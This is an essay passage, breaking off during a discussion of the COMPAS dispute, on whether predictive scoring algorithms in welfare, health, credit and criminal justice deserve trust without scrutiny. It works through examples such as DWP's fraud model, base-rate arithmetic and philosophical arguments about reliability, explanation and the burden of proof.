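# Should powerful predictive algorithms be trusted without scrutiny of their reasoning and ethics?

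## What a predictive score is and what scrutinising it involves

A predictive score is a number or category, computed from data about a person, that estimates how likely some future event is for that person. Lenders use scores to estimate repayment, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. American courts consult one called COMPAS when they set bail, and Dutch probation officers have used another, OxRec, to estimate reoffending. People disagree about whether a good record of past prediction is reason enough to act on such a score.

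### Early warnings

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people may understand a fast machine only after it has finished its task, when their criticism comes too late to matter. He also warned that a factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener advised that if nobody can stop a machine in time, people should check before starting it that its goal is the one they truly want.

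Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, went further in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that a Eurozine essay quotes at length, he wrote that programmers leave and their systems keep growing, until institutions depend on decisions whose criteria no one can know. He had another objection, which would stand even if everyone understood the programs and they became more accurate. *Judging Computation* quotes him granting that computers can make judicial decisions. But according to Just Tech's summary of the book, he held that they should never make important ones, because they lack compassion and wisdom.

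Two later books applied the argument to commercial scoring. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in *The Black Box Society* (2015), described firms that judge people by secret methods. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), singled out models that are opaque, operate at large scale and harm the people they score.

### From target to decision

A benefits agency that wants to catch fraud has to choose a target, the recorded outcome that its model will learn to predict. Fraud is the construct, meaning what the agency actually cares about, but it depends on intent, which no database records. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) instead used whether the claim contained an inaccuracy. That target groups people who lied with people who misread the form, so a model could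 predict inaccuracies perfectly and still not tell the two apart.

Gaps of this sort are common. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, set out construct, target and decision for eight systems, among them these four:

| System | Construct | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or multiple referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
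| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to put a patient in a high-risk health programme |
| Navigate | School dropout | Varies by school, e.g. graduation within four years | Whether to offer a student help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |

Healthcare costs can be a misleading proxy for medical risk because equally sick patients don't always incur equal costs. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a case in which researchers found that scores appeared to match costs well for both Black and White patients, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

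After choosing a target, the agency assembles past cases, but earlier decisions affected the outcomes in those cases. A child-welfare office, for example, may want to know a child's risk if nobody intervenes. Its records include children whose families received services, and some of those children did well because of the services. A model that learns from all the records will rate similar children as low-risk, and the office will then turn away children whom services would have helped. In symbols, the office wants E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention for a person with features *X*. The model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under officials' past practices. Training only on cases without intervention fixes this if the recorded features account for any link between officials' choices and the children's underlying risk, and if some children of every kind went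 without help.

This mistake is easy to make. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write code for such risk models. Without a hint in the prompt, the five newest handled the problem in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate across the study rose to 99–100%. In 57% of the newest models' child-welfare responses to prompts without a hint, the accompanying text mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it.

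Training turns the records into a rule. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) describes the basic method, which groups together all past people with the same recorded features *x* and calculates *q*ₓ, the share of them for whom the event happened. That share determines the best prediction for anyone with features *x*, so they all get the same one. With dozens of features, most groups would be tiny or empty, so real models also draw on people who are merely similar. In an example from *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), a skilled driver with a red sports car therefore pays more for insurance because of other people's accidents. A tracking device in the car may lower the price, but only by comparing the driver with a narrower group.

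Someone must then choose the score above which the agency acts. This choice weighs harm to honest claimants against missed fraud, so it cannot be made from the data alone. DWP runs such a system for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes a model that learned from past fraudulent claims and flags claims that score above a threshold. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025, a member of staff then approves or declines the request without seeing the score or knowing that a model referred the case.

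### A worked example

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 claimants, of whom 2% commit fraud. Its model flags 80% of the fraudsters and 10% of everyone else.

| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 people flagged, 160 (14%) are guilty. The other 980 are false positives, people flagged as high risk who did not commit fraud. A caseworker who hears that the model "catches 80% of fraud" could easily take a flag to mean an 80% chance of guilt.

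The figure is so much lower because of the base rate, the share of a population for whom the predicted event really happens. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters 49 to 1, so a tenth of the honest claimants is far more people than four fifths of the fraudsters. If the base rate were 20% and the model's two error rates stayed the same, it would flag 2,400 people, two thirds of them guilty. The invented 2% is plausible. In *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a UK Parliament written answer, the government put benefit fraud at 2.2%, though it didn't specify whether it meant claims or money.

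Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a rule that flagged nobody would classify 98% of claimants correctly, while the model classifies 89.8% correctly.

Two other measures do better, and they measure different things. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk go on to have the event. The agency's software would be well calibrated if it printed "14%" beside every flagged name and "0.5%" beside the rest. It would be equally well calibrated if it printed "2%" beside all 10,000 names, but those scores would not help the agency choose whom to check.

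AUC measures how well a model tells people apart. It is the chance that the model ranks a random person who has the event above a random person who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, if we draw one fraudster and one honest claimant at random, only the fraudster is flagged in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of draws. In another 26% they tie, either because both have flags (8%) or because neither does (18%), and ties count half. The AUC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, better than the 0.7 to 0.8 that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give for a typical model in use. It would still be 0.85 with a base rate of 20%, but the share of flagged claimants who are fraudsters would be quite different, so an official who knows only the AUC can't work out how likely a flagged claimant is to be a fraudster.

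Ratios have the same weakness. DWP reports that its advances model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. If 2% of the random group were fraudulent (the department's record includes no figure), three times that rate would be 6%, and 94 of every 100 referrals would be legitimate. The comparison is a good one because staff review both kinds of case without knowing which is which. But DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when an official then refuses the payment, so a mistaken refusal counts as a success. Still, honest claimants usually lose little, since the median delay is one day when staff approve a flagged request.

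### What gets automated

Institutions hand quite different things to computers under the name of automation, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan separate three.

Some software applies written rules that people have already agreed on, such as the conditions for a benefit. Its problems come from coding errors and rigidity. In one American care programme, an assessor recorded no foot problems for a person because they were an amputee.

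Other software imitates human judgement. A model trained on teachers' past marks can grade essays, and it may match those marks fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary without checking whether the essay makes sense. It can also reproduce the teachers' prejudices.

Most disputes about scores concern the remaining form, in which the rules come from data. A computer finds whichever features predict a target, and the institution bases its decision on the prediction. Wang and colleagues coined the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about them based on that prediction. Its attraction is that a criterion counts only as far as it demonstrably predicts something. Its drawback is that the target has to capture all the institution's aims. A college that admits students by predicted grades has no obvious way to consider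 need or what an applicant would add to campus life.

In benefit fraud, the forms can overlap. If an algorithm is trained to predict what officials decided about earlier claims, its score looks like a forecast but partly reproduces those officials' judgments, including their mistakes.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people who use it or are affected by it cannot tell how it reaches its outputs. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), traced opacity to secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and the complexity of the models, each of which calls for a different remedy.

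DWP's public record gives the purpose and output of the advances model, but the department has chosen to withhold the model's architecture, training data and scale of use, citing an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, puts the scale at around one million people in a year in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. Agencies do have a reason for some secrecy, since a fraudster who knows what raises a score can avoid it. Ariane Adam of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, argued that without transparency a system cannot be evaluated, so nobody can tell whether it works reliably, lawfully or fairly. DWP's fairness assessment has since weakened that argument a little, though the department chose the measures and judged the results itself.

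Disclosure does not help people who lack the technical knowledge to use it. Few claimants or caseworkers could read the code of a fraud model, so they need someone competent to read it for them. This is one purpose of an audit, in which someone other than a system's maker examines it against stated standards.

Even experts may not fully understand a complex model. Chris Volinsky, whose team competed for the Netflix Prize for film recommendations, told the *Eurozine* essayist that the final solution combined more than 800 models, with "no way to comprehend that fully". The essayist doubts that this problem is new or fatal. Weizenbaum thought that nobody could properly comprehend a 1980s economic simulation of ten thousand lines, and aircraft makers cope by having separate teams write duplicate control programs and checking that the outputs agree. This is a serious argument for judging systems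 by their outputs, but it applies less well to scores about people, because an engineer can specify what an aircraft's controls should do, whereas a benefits agency checks its fraud score against a record that may itself be wrong.

### Logical and ethical basis

Scrutinising a predictive score involves checking, on logical grounds, whether the target, the data and the inference support the conclusion someone draws about a person, and considering, on ethical grounds, whether it is right to decide about people this way.

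A predictive method can produce good results even when the inference behind it is faulty. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. The method works if the only supplier makes small sizes red and large sizes blue, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster. It would fail if the supplier changed the colours, but the coach could not learn this from its past success. Wang and colleagues describe a real mismatch between past data and present use. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pre-trial tool, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

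Validation, which means checking a model's predictions against real outcomes in the population where it is used, can reveal that error, but not a badly chosen target if the check uses the same target. Coston therefore proposes also testing whether the model predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. In a university admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race, although Coston treats a failure as inconclusive.

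A score with sound logic may still be objectionable. Many US states limit how much car insurers may consider events such as the death of a spouse or child, even though the resulting financial strain can make a claim more likely. The objection is that people should not pay higher premiums because of events they could not control. Other ethical questions are whether people can do anything to earn a different result, and whether a decision is contestable, meaning that they can in practice challenge it, have it reviewed and get it corrected. The need for such protections depends partly on the stakes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan see little need for them in credit-card fraud detection, where the bank bears most of the cost of an error.

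The health-cost score shows why neither kind of scrutiny can replace the other. If the health system wanted to find the sickest patients, cost was the wrong target, and choosing a better one would fix the problem. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the system might have wanted to save money regardless of whose health suffered. In that case the target was right, and the objection is to the goal. The model would predict costs equally accurately in both cases.

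## Is a good track record enough? The philosophical arguments

Philosophers who defend opaque algorithms mostly accept that nobody will ever follow the calculations inside a large model. They argue that people can still have good reason to believe its outputs. Many critics agree, but argue that good reason to believe a prediction is not enough to justify acting on it, because an institution may also have obligations to the person concerned.

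### Reliability without understanding

Reliabilism is a view in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so people can trust their eyes without knowing how vision works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medical software and call the result computational reliabilism. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

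1. A doctor is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it.
2. Doctors can have good evidence that an algorithm is reliable without knowing how it works.
3. So a doctor can be justified in believing the output of an algorithm that nobody understands.

They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Evidence of its reliability could come from comparing its outputs with known solutions and experimental data, checking that its results don't depend on one way of building the model, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert judgement.

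Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would do better. A common way to explain an opaque model is to run a second program that reports which features mattered, but the doctor can't see how that program works either, so the same problem remains. This is a good objection to explanations added afterwards, but it has much less force against a model simple enough to work out by hand, where the rule that produces the score is also the explanation. Durán and Jongsma don't dismiss transparency altogether. At one point they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) ask how that fits with the claim that reliability does not require transparency.

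Durán (2025), a reliabilist, argues in *Beyond transparency* that a good track record is not enough. He counts an algorithm as reliable only if it would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, including new ones. He illustrates the difference between a good track record and reliability with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not just memorised quirks of the photos.

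That check suggests that the two sets of photos differed in some regular way, but not that the difference was related to crime. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang were not justified in believing that anyone was a criminal, however accurate the network was. What counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and the network contained no concept of either.

Durán also treats the AUC as if it meant that the network classified 95% of faces correctly, but AUC measures how well the network ranks criminals above non-criminals. Even if the network did catch 95% of criminals and clear 95% of everyone else, about 84% of the people it flagged would be innocent in a population where 1% are criminals. About 39% of the people in Wu and Zhang's photos were criminals by their definition, so even a genuine track record on those photos would be weak evidence of how often the network's flags would be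 correct among the general public.

Durán adds that the Ptolemaic model predicted the planets' positions well while misdescribing how they move. This example is weaker than the one about faces, because someone who only wanted to know where Mars would appear next month could reasonably have used Ptolemy's tables. The model's good predictions justified relying on further predictions of the same kind, even though they did not establish the theory.

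He therefore asks for evidence beyond technical performance. A model's concepts should connect with what specialists know about the subject, and other people should have debated and replicated its results. By this standard, a model that predicts which benefit claims are inaccurate would not justify beliefs about fraud until someone had defended the link between inaccuracy and fraud. So even this defence of black boxes requires people to check what a model predicts and whether that represents what they want to know.

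A predictive algorithm also needs to be checked in each place it is used. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. The clinicians may sometimes have been wrong, but the system's reputation in the United States could not establish whether they were.

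Another difficulty, according to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that a single error can be serious enough to destroy an algorithm's claim to reliability even if it hardly changes the average. For example, the software that guided the Ariane 5 rocket had worked on Ariane 4. But about 37 seconds into Ariane 5's flight 501, a velocity reading exceeded the largest number that one part of the program could store, and the rocket destroyed itself. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) tries to answer Humphreys's objection.

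Durán replies that some grave errors are bad luck, like a wrong guess from a student who generally understands the material. To check whether an error was bad luck, he suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic, and people should revise their trust in the algorithm.

This test is of little use for most predictive scores. A fixed model gives the same score whenever it receives the same data, so nearly every serious error will recur. In Durán's own example, NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, for drug misuse because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. Running the system again would not have helped her. Someone had to check the data behind her score, and good results for thousands of other patients gave no one a reason to do so.

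### The argument from medicine

Some medical ethicists think that the demand for explanations is itself dangerous. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, who defend interpretability, report the charge that putting it ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". The case for the charge is this:

1. Doctors often don't know why treatments work, and plausible theories about why they should work have often been wrong.
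2. Careful testing can show that something works when nobody knows why.
3. Using a less accurate system leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
4. So hospitals should not reject a more accurate system merely because nobody can explain it.

The history of medicine supports the first two premises well. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy until trials disproved their theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. In one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who did not.

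But in these trials, researchers gave a treatment to some patients and not to others, then compared the results. A predictive record contains no such comparison. It shows that scores matched outcomes, but not whether patients do better when doctors act on the scores. The argument from medicine therefore supports trials of algorithms in use, limited to the tasks they are meant for, with new checks as circumstances change, but it does not justify a hospital's decision to buy a model based on its AUC.

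Véliz and colleagues point to another difference: aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Even an unchanging model can go out of date. They imagine one that has correctly learned to expect severe cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may go on overrating the danger, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. This would be hard to notice, because a patient who had an unnecessary operation looks much like one whom surgery saved. Véliz and colleagues believe that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

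Wang and colleagues mention a real hospital model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care, and the extra care had improved their results. A defender of black boxes can say that the model was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care. This is correct, but someone has to notice the mistake before it harms patients. Researchers noticed it in this case because they could read a rule linking asthma to low risk. Testing the model's accuracy on the same hospital's records would not have revealed the problem, because the rule would have raised the model's score.

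The argument that careful testing can replace explanation depends on the testing an institution actually does, which makes it harder to apply to courts or welfare offices. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released, and few agencies run randomised trials.

### From belief to action

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that doctors should do whatever a reliable algorithm recommends. They regard a justified belief as necessary for action but not sufficient. Véliz and colleagues agree. An algorithm may justify a doctor in believing that a patient has cancer without justifying chemotherapy. Their shared argument is short:

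1. A decision to act must weigh benefits, harms and the wishes of the person affected.
2. Reliability justifies only a belief about the facts.
3. So a reliable prediction does not by itself justify acting on it.

Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. More accurate predictions would help both groups, but doctors would still have to decide how many babies it is acceptable to treat unnecessarily to catch one infection early.

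Almost nobody disputes the conclusion. The disagreement is over whether belief and action stay separate in practice. Véliz and colleagues doubt that they do, because a diagnostic algorithm may contain an assumption about what counts as a normal body, and a program that recommends treatments may contain one about how much pain a longer life is worth. A patient with different priorities could not tell that the program had assumed otherwise. Durán and Jongsma want software to offer several treatments, with their risks and side effects, for the doctor to discuss with the patient. They attribute the loss of autonomy to the lack of choice, not to opacity.

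That is a reasonable answer for a patient who has a doctor to talk to. It is less helpful to someone whose benefit claim has passed a threshold in an automated system, because the agency has already combined the prediction with a judgement about acceptable errors, and a human reviewer may not separate the two. Véliz and colleagues warn of automation complacency, people's tendency to overestimate how reliable decision-support systems are. They suggest that transparency might protect against it, but leave the question open.

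### Do critics apply a double standard?

Judges and doctors cannot fully describe how they reach their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque. They worry that people hold automated systems to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in three steps, which in substance are:

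1. Opaque AI is no less transparent than a human decision-maker.
2. If that is so, people are wrong to complain that it should be more transparent.
3. So the complaint is wrong.

Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a team of psychologists who think people might apply a double standard because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, some of the demand for explanations from algorithms rests on that mistake, though the demand could still be justified on other grounds.

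Hill rejects the second step. One reason to reject it is that if officials are as opaque as software, we could equally respond by asking more of officials. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also reject the demand for equal treatment. They argue that in some kinds of situation algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

A different reply accepts that the standards should be equal but says that Zerilli and colleagues compare the wrong things. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that no one person usually decides on hiring, credit or admissions as they see fit. Several people do so under formal rules, with procedures for correcting mistakes. A score used in such decisions replaces part of a bureaucracy, so one should compare it with the bureaucracy's procedures and leave private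 thoughts out of it. They quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says that conventional systems require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". On this view:

1. Institutions must give reasons for important decisions because nobody can inspect the minds of the people who make them.
2. A score that helps to make such decisions is also hard to inspect, and can also be wrong.
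3. So an institution that uses one must still give reasons.

This reply uses the main evidence for the double-standard argument, the opacity of human minds, as grounds for rejecting its conclusion and demanding reasons. The reply works best for welfare, credit and hiring. It is weaker where an institution has left a decision to one person's judgement, as a hospital may with a diagnosis. It also describes bureaucracies at their best. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan concede that real ones can be as capricious and inscrutable as individuals, and more dehumanising.

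Holding algorithms to the same standard as humans could be quite demanding. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, proposes keeping the existing human standard of explanation for public decisions that AI supports. The agency would remain responsible and have to answer questions in ordinary language, however it reached the decision. The essay argues that disclosing the algorithm is no substitute, since mathematical detail does not give a citizen the agency's reasons.

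One weakness of this proposal is that an official can write an acceptable reason for a decision that a score in fact determined. Another is that the reasons given for a final decision may not explain an earlier decision. For example, staff who review DWP's referred requests for benefit advances can explain why they refuse a payment, but they cannot explain why one claimant had to wait for a review and another did not, because they do not know that a model chose the case.

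### Consistent but arbitrary

Software does have one clear advantage over officials, which is that it applies the same rule to everyone. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman to show why this may not be enough. A decision can be arbitrary because an institution applies its rules haphazardly, so that two similar people get different results. It can also be arbitrary because nobody has a good reason for the rule, even if the institution applies it perfectly. The coach who always picks runners by shoe colour is arbitrary in this second way unless the colour tells him something about speed. The argument is:

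1. People are entitled to have important decisions about them rest on good reasons.
2. An institution can apply a rule consistently without having a good reason for it.
3. So consistency does not show that a scoring system treats people acceptably.

Accuracy can give an institution a reason to use a feature, which consistency could not, because using features that predict the outcome serves the institution's goals. A lender who wants loans repaid, for example, has some reason to use anything that predicts repayment. But that reason is only as good as the match between what is being predicted and what the lender wants, and it lapses if the pattern stops holding. The lender also cannot give it to an applicant as a reason about them if it means only that other people with the same feature tended to default.

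Software is not always consistent over time either. A lender may update its model between two applications from equally qualified people. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that inconsistency harms people partly by making it hard to plan, since they cannot know what will count when they apply.

Creel and Hellman observe that American law often requires the government to have a rational basis for its decisions but places no such duty on companies. In theory, competition should drive out firms that choose customers or staff for bad reasons, and a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. But trying elsewhere helps much less if the other firms use the same scoring software.

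### What institutions owe to the people they score

So far the arguments have mostly concerned whether an institution is entitled to use a score. A separate argument starts from the interests of the person scored, whom philosophers call the decision-subject. Kate Vredenburgh defended a moral right to explanation in 2022. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, say that she grounds it in "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to contest decisions. It also bears on how people find their way through society's rules to reach their goals. Put as an argument:

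1. People have a serious interest in being able to plan around the rules that govern them and to object when institutions get things wrong.
2. They cannot do either without some knowledge of how institutions decide.
3. So institutions that make important decisions about people owe them explanations.

According to Huang and Grote, some critics say that this would demand far more openness from algorithms than anyone expects of service industries, public policy or even good science. Others accept the interest that Vredenburgh identifies but doubt that explanations serve it, because an explanation may miss what made the difference, or may require statistical knowledge that most people lack. If that objection holds, people still have the interest and are owed something else that serves it, perhaps a competent advocate or an independent review.

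Huang and Grote place David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl among those who think that informed self-advocacy alone cannot establish a right to explanation and that the right needs a more basic moral concept. One reason to look for such a concept is that a person might have no further dealings with an institution and no chance of overturning its decision. An explanation would then be of little use for self-advocacy, yet many people would still think that the institution owed that person an account of how it had treated them.

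Huang and Grote contribute a distinction between three purposes that an explanation can serve, which people tend to confuse. For example, a bank might refuse someone a loan.

- Justification concerns whether the bank should use the model at all. It covers everyone the model might score, and includes both its reliability and moral questions such as fairness.
- Recourse concerns what the applicant can do to get a better decision next time.
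- Contestability concerns whether the applicant can get the past decision revoked. Huang and Grote concentrate on whether they have enough information to demand this.

Developers and institutions bear the burden of proving that a model is reliable, because ordinary people can't run the statistics. The public has to rely on experts for this, much as it does in science, but is entitled to assurance that the experts have done the work. But someone who contests a decision has to find the error themselves, even though the institution holds most of the information they would need.

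A good track record bears directly on justification, where Huang and Grote agree that reliability is a matter of overall performance. Developers normally establish reliability by testing a model on data not used to train it, which they can do without examining how it works. But suppose a loan applicant tells a bank that her file contains someone else's debt. The bank cannot answer her by pointing out that its model is right about 95% of applicants. She may be one of the other 5%, and her claim is evidence that she is.

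The three purposes also call for different information. A bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. It may help with recourse, but it would not reveal the wrong debt. Huang and Grote conclude that such explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data, and propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing. The applicant could then ask what would happen without the debt, though she would still need some reason to suspect it.

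### *Against Predictive Optimization*

Wang and colleagues combine many of these concerns into a case against predictive optimization, their term for using machine-learned predictions to make decisions about people. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages from sources that included the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, papers from a leading machine-learning conference and prize competitions for predictive models. They found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and chose eight for close study because these involved serious decisions, were widespread and still in use, and had enough documentation.

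The eight were COMPAS, the Allegheny child-welfare tool, HireVue's hiring software, the student-support system Navigate, the lender Upstart, Facebook's suicide prediction, the health programme ImpactPro and Velogica, which assesses life insurance applicants. Developers commonly claimed their products were accurate, fair and efficient. Upstart, for example, said it had fully automated 73% of its loans.

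Against these claims Wang and colleagues set seven flaws:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a move to another city, which extra support won't prevent |
| The target differs from the construct | Courts want to know about crime, but models learn from arrests, which also reflect where police patrol |
| The training data differ from the cases in use | Upstart knows how borrowers repaid, but not how the people it rejected would have |
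| Social outcomes are hard to predict | People commit some crimes on the spur of the moment |
| Performance differs between groups | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after critics found racial bias in the similar Allegheny one |
| Proper contestability uses up the promised savings | Defendants cannot correct the criminal history that COMPAS uses |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed younger, giving them less reason to look after their kidneys |

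They then checked every system for every flaw and reported at least some evidence in all 56 combinations. From this they argue:

1. To be legitimate, a system must at least achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that people claim for it.
2. The seven flaws undermine those claims, and they arise from the method itself, so technical repairs will not remove them.
3. New systems of this type will therefore probably fail as well.
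4. So people should presume that such a system is illegitimate until its developer or user shows otherwise.

Every cell of the table is filled, but the evidence is concrete in 22 of the 56 combinations and partial or circumstantial in the other 34. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which researchers have studied most, account for 12 of the 22 concrete cases, and Velogica accounts for none. Wang and colleagues say that partial evidence often reflects secrecy or a lack of research. That is a good reason to demand more disclosure, but it doesn't show that a system has a particular flaw.

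Wang and colleagues selected prominent, high-stakes systems and drew their list of flaws from past controversies, so it is less surprising that the flaws closely fit the cases than it would be in a random sample. The cases show that the flaws recur in important systems. The wider claim about new systems depends more on the argument that each flaw comes from a step every such project has to take, such as choosing a target or using past data. That argument shows that the flaws are always possible, but their seriousness has to be assessed case by case.

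This is perhaps why the conclusion is only a presumption. Wang and colleagues allow that a developer could rebut it, and offer 27 questions for deciding whether one has. They require little justification from a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday. They require more when the decision is more severe, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when the decision concerns burdens such as detention rather than opportunities such as a university place. They also usually require more of governments than of companies.

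### Who else should carry the burden, and what delay costs

A presumption against scores can favour whatever they would replace. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased. They also acknowledge that written rules are often crude, that agencies rarely test whether they work, and that organised groups can get themselves favourable treatment. Several of the seven flaws also apply to these alternatives. An experienced caseworker, for example, also has to predict something hard to predict, relies on experience that may no longer apply, and may never learn how the cases they turned away would have gone.

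Wang and colleagues base the burden of proof partly on the principle that power over people always needs justification. By that principle, officials need to justify their power too, and it would be odd to require validation of a model but not of the process it would replace. An agency that rejects a score should therefore be able to say what its caseworkers are trying to achieve, how often they succeed and how someone can challenge their decisions.

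There are still reasons to require more evidence for a new model than for the process it would replace. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every case, while caseworkers make different mistakes. People may also have learned how to challenge the existing process. And developers hold most of the evidence about their models, so they can produce it more easily than their critics can. These reasons affect how much evidence each side should supply, but the existing process should still be compared with the model.

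Wang and colleagues partly accept this. They say a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, either fails to fix its shortcomings or does serious harm of its own. They suggest simpler models, rules based on broad categories, lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, and reforms that make the rationed resource less scarce. A lottery for research grants is easy to imagine, but they concede that one may be unsuitable for bail.

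If an algorithm is better, waiting for proof delays its benefits, and the expected loss from waiting depends on how good the existing evidence is. Suppose a new model would help a group of hospitals catch 100 more dangerous infections a year if its developer is right, and cause them to miss 100 more if the developer is wrong. If the chance that the developer is right is 60%, adopting the model now brings an expected gain of 20 infections caught a year (60 minus 40). If the hospitals first ran a year-long trial that settled the question, they would forgo those 20. Afterwards they would use the model only if it worked, for an expected gain of 60 a year instead of 20, so they would make up the loss in six months.

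At 95% confidence, by contrast, running the trial would mean catching 90 fewer infections while it lasted and only 5 more a year afterwards, so the hospitals would take 18 years to break even. Both calculations assume that without a trial nobody would ever discover that the model was bad. Using the model for a randomly chosen half of patients during the trial would halve the loss during that period. The hard part in practice is knowing whether one's confidence should be 60% or 95%, and a developer's figures from another population may not be enough to tell.

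Delaying a tool does not always protect the people it would score. If a bail tool would let courts release more defendants without increasing crime, those additional defendants would stay in jail while the tool was being tested.

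## What the mathematics of a score leaves undecided

A court that adopts a bail tool has to decide how the tool's mistakes should be distributed among different people, and evidence of accuracy can't settle that. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, which ranked defendants by risk about equally well among Black and White defendants.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. For the ProPublica investigation *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They described Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and Vernon Prater, a White 41-year-old shoplifter with convictions for armed robbery. Borden scored 8 and Prater 3. Two years later Borden had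 no new charges, while Prater was in prison for stealing from a warehouse.

Two cases prove little, but ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives counts for everyone in its sample. It treats a score of 5 or more as high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years, by ProPublica's definition | 51% | 39% |
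| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a high-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a high-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

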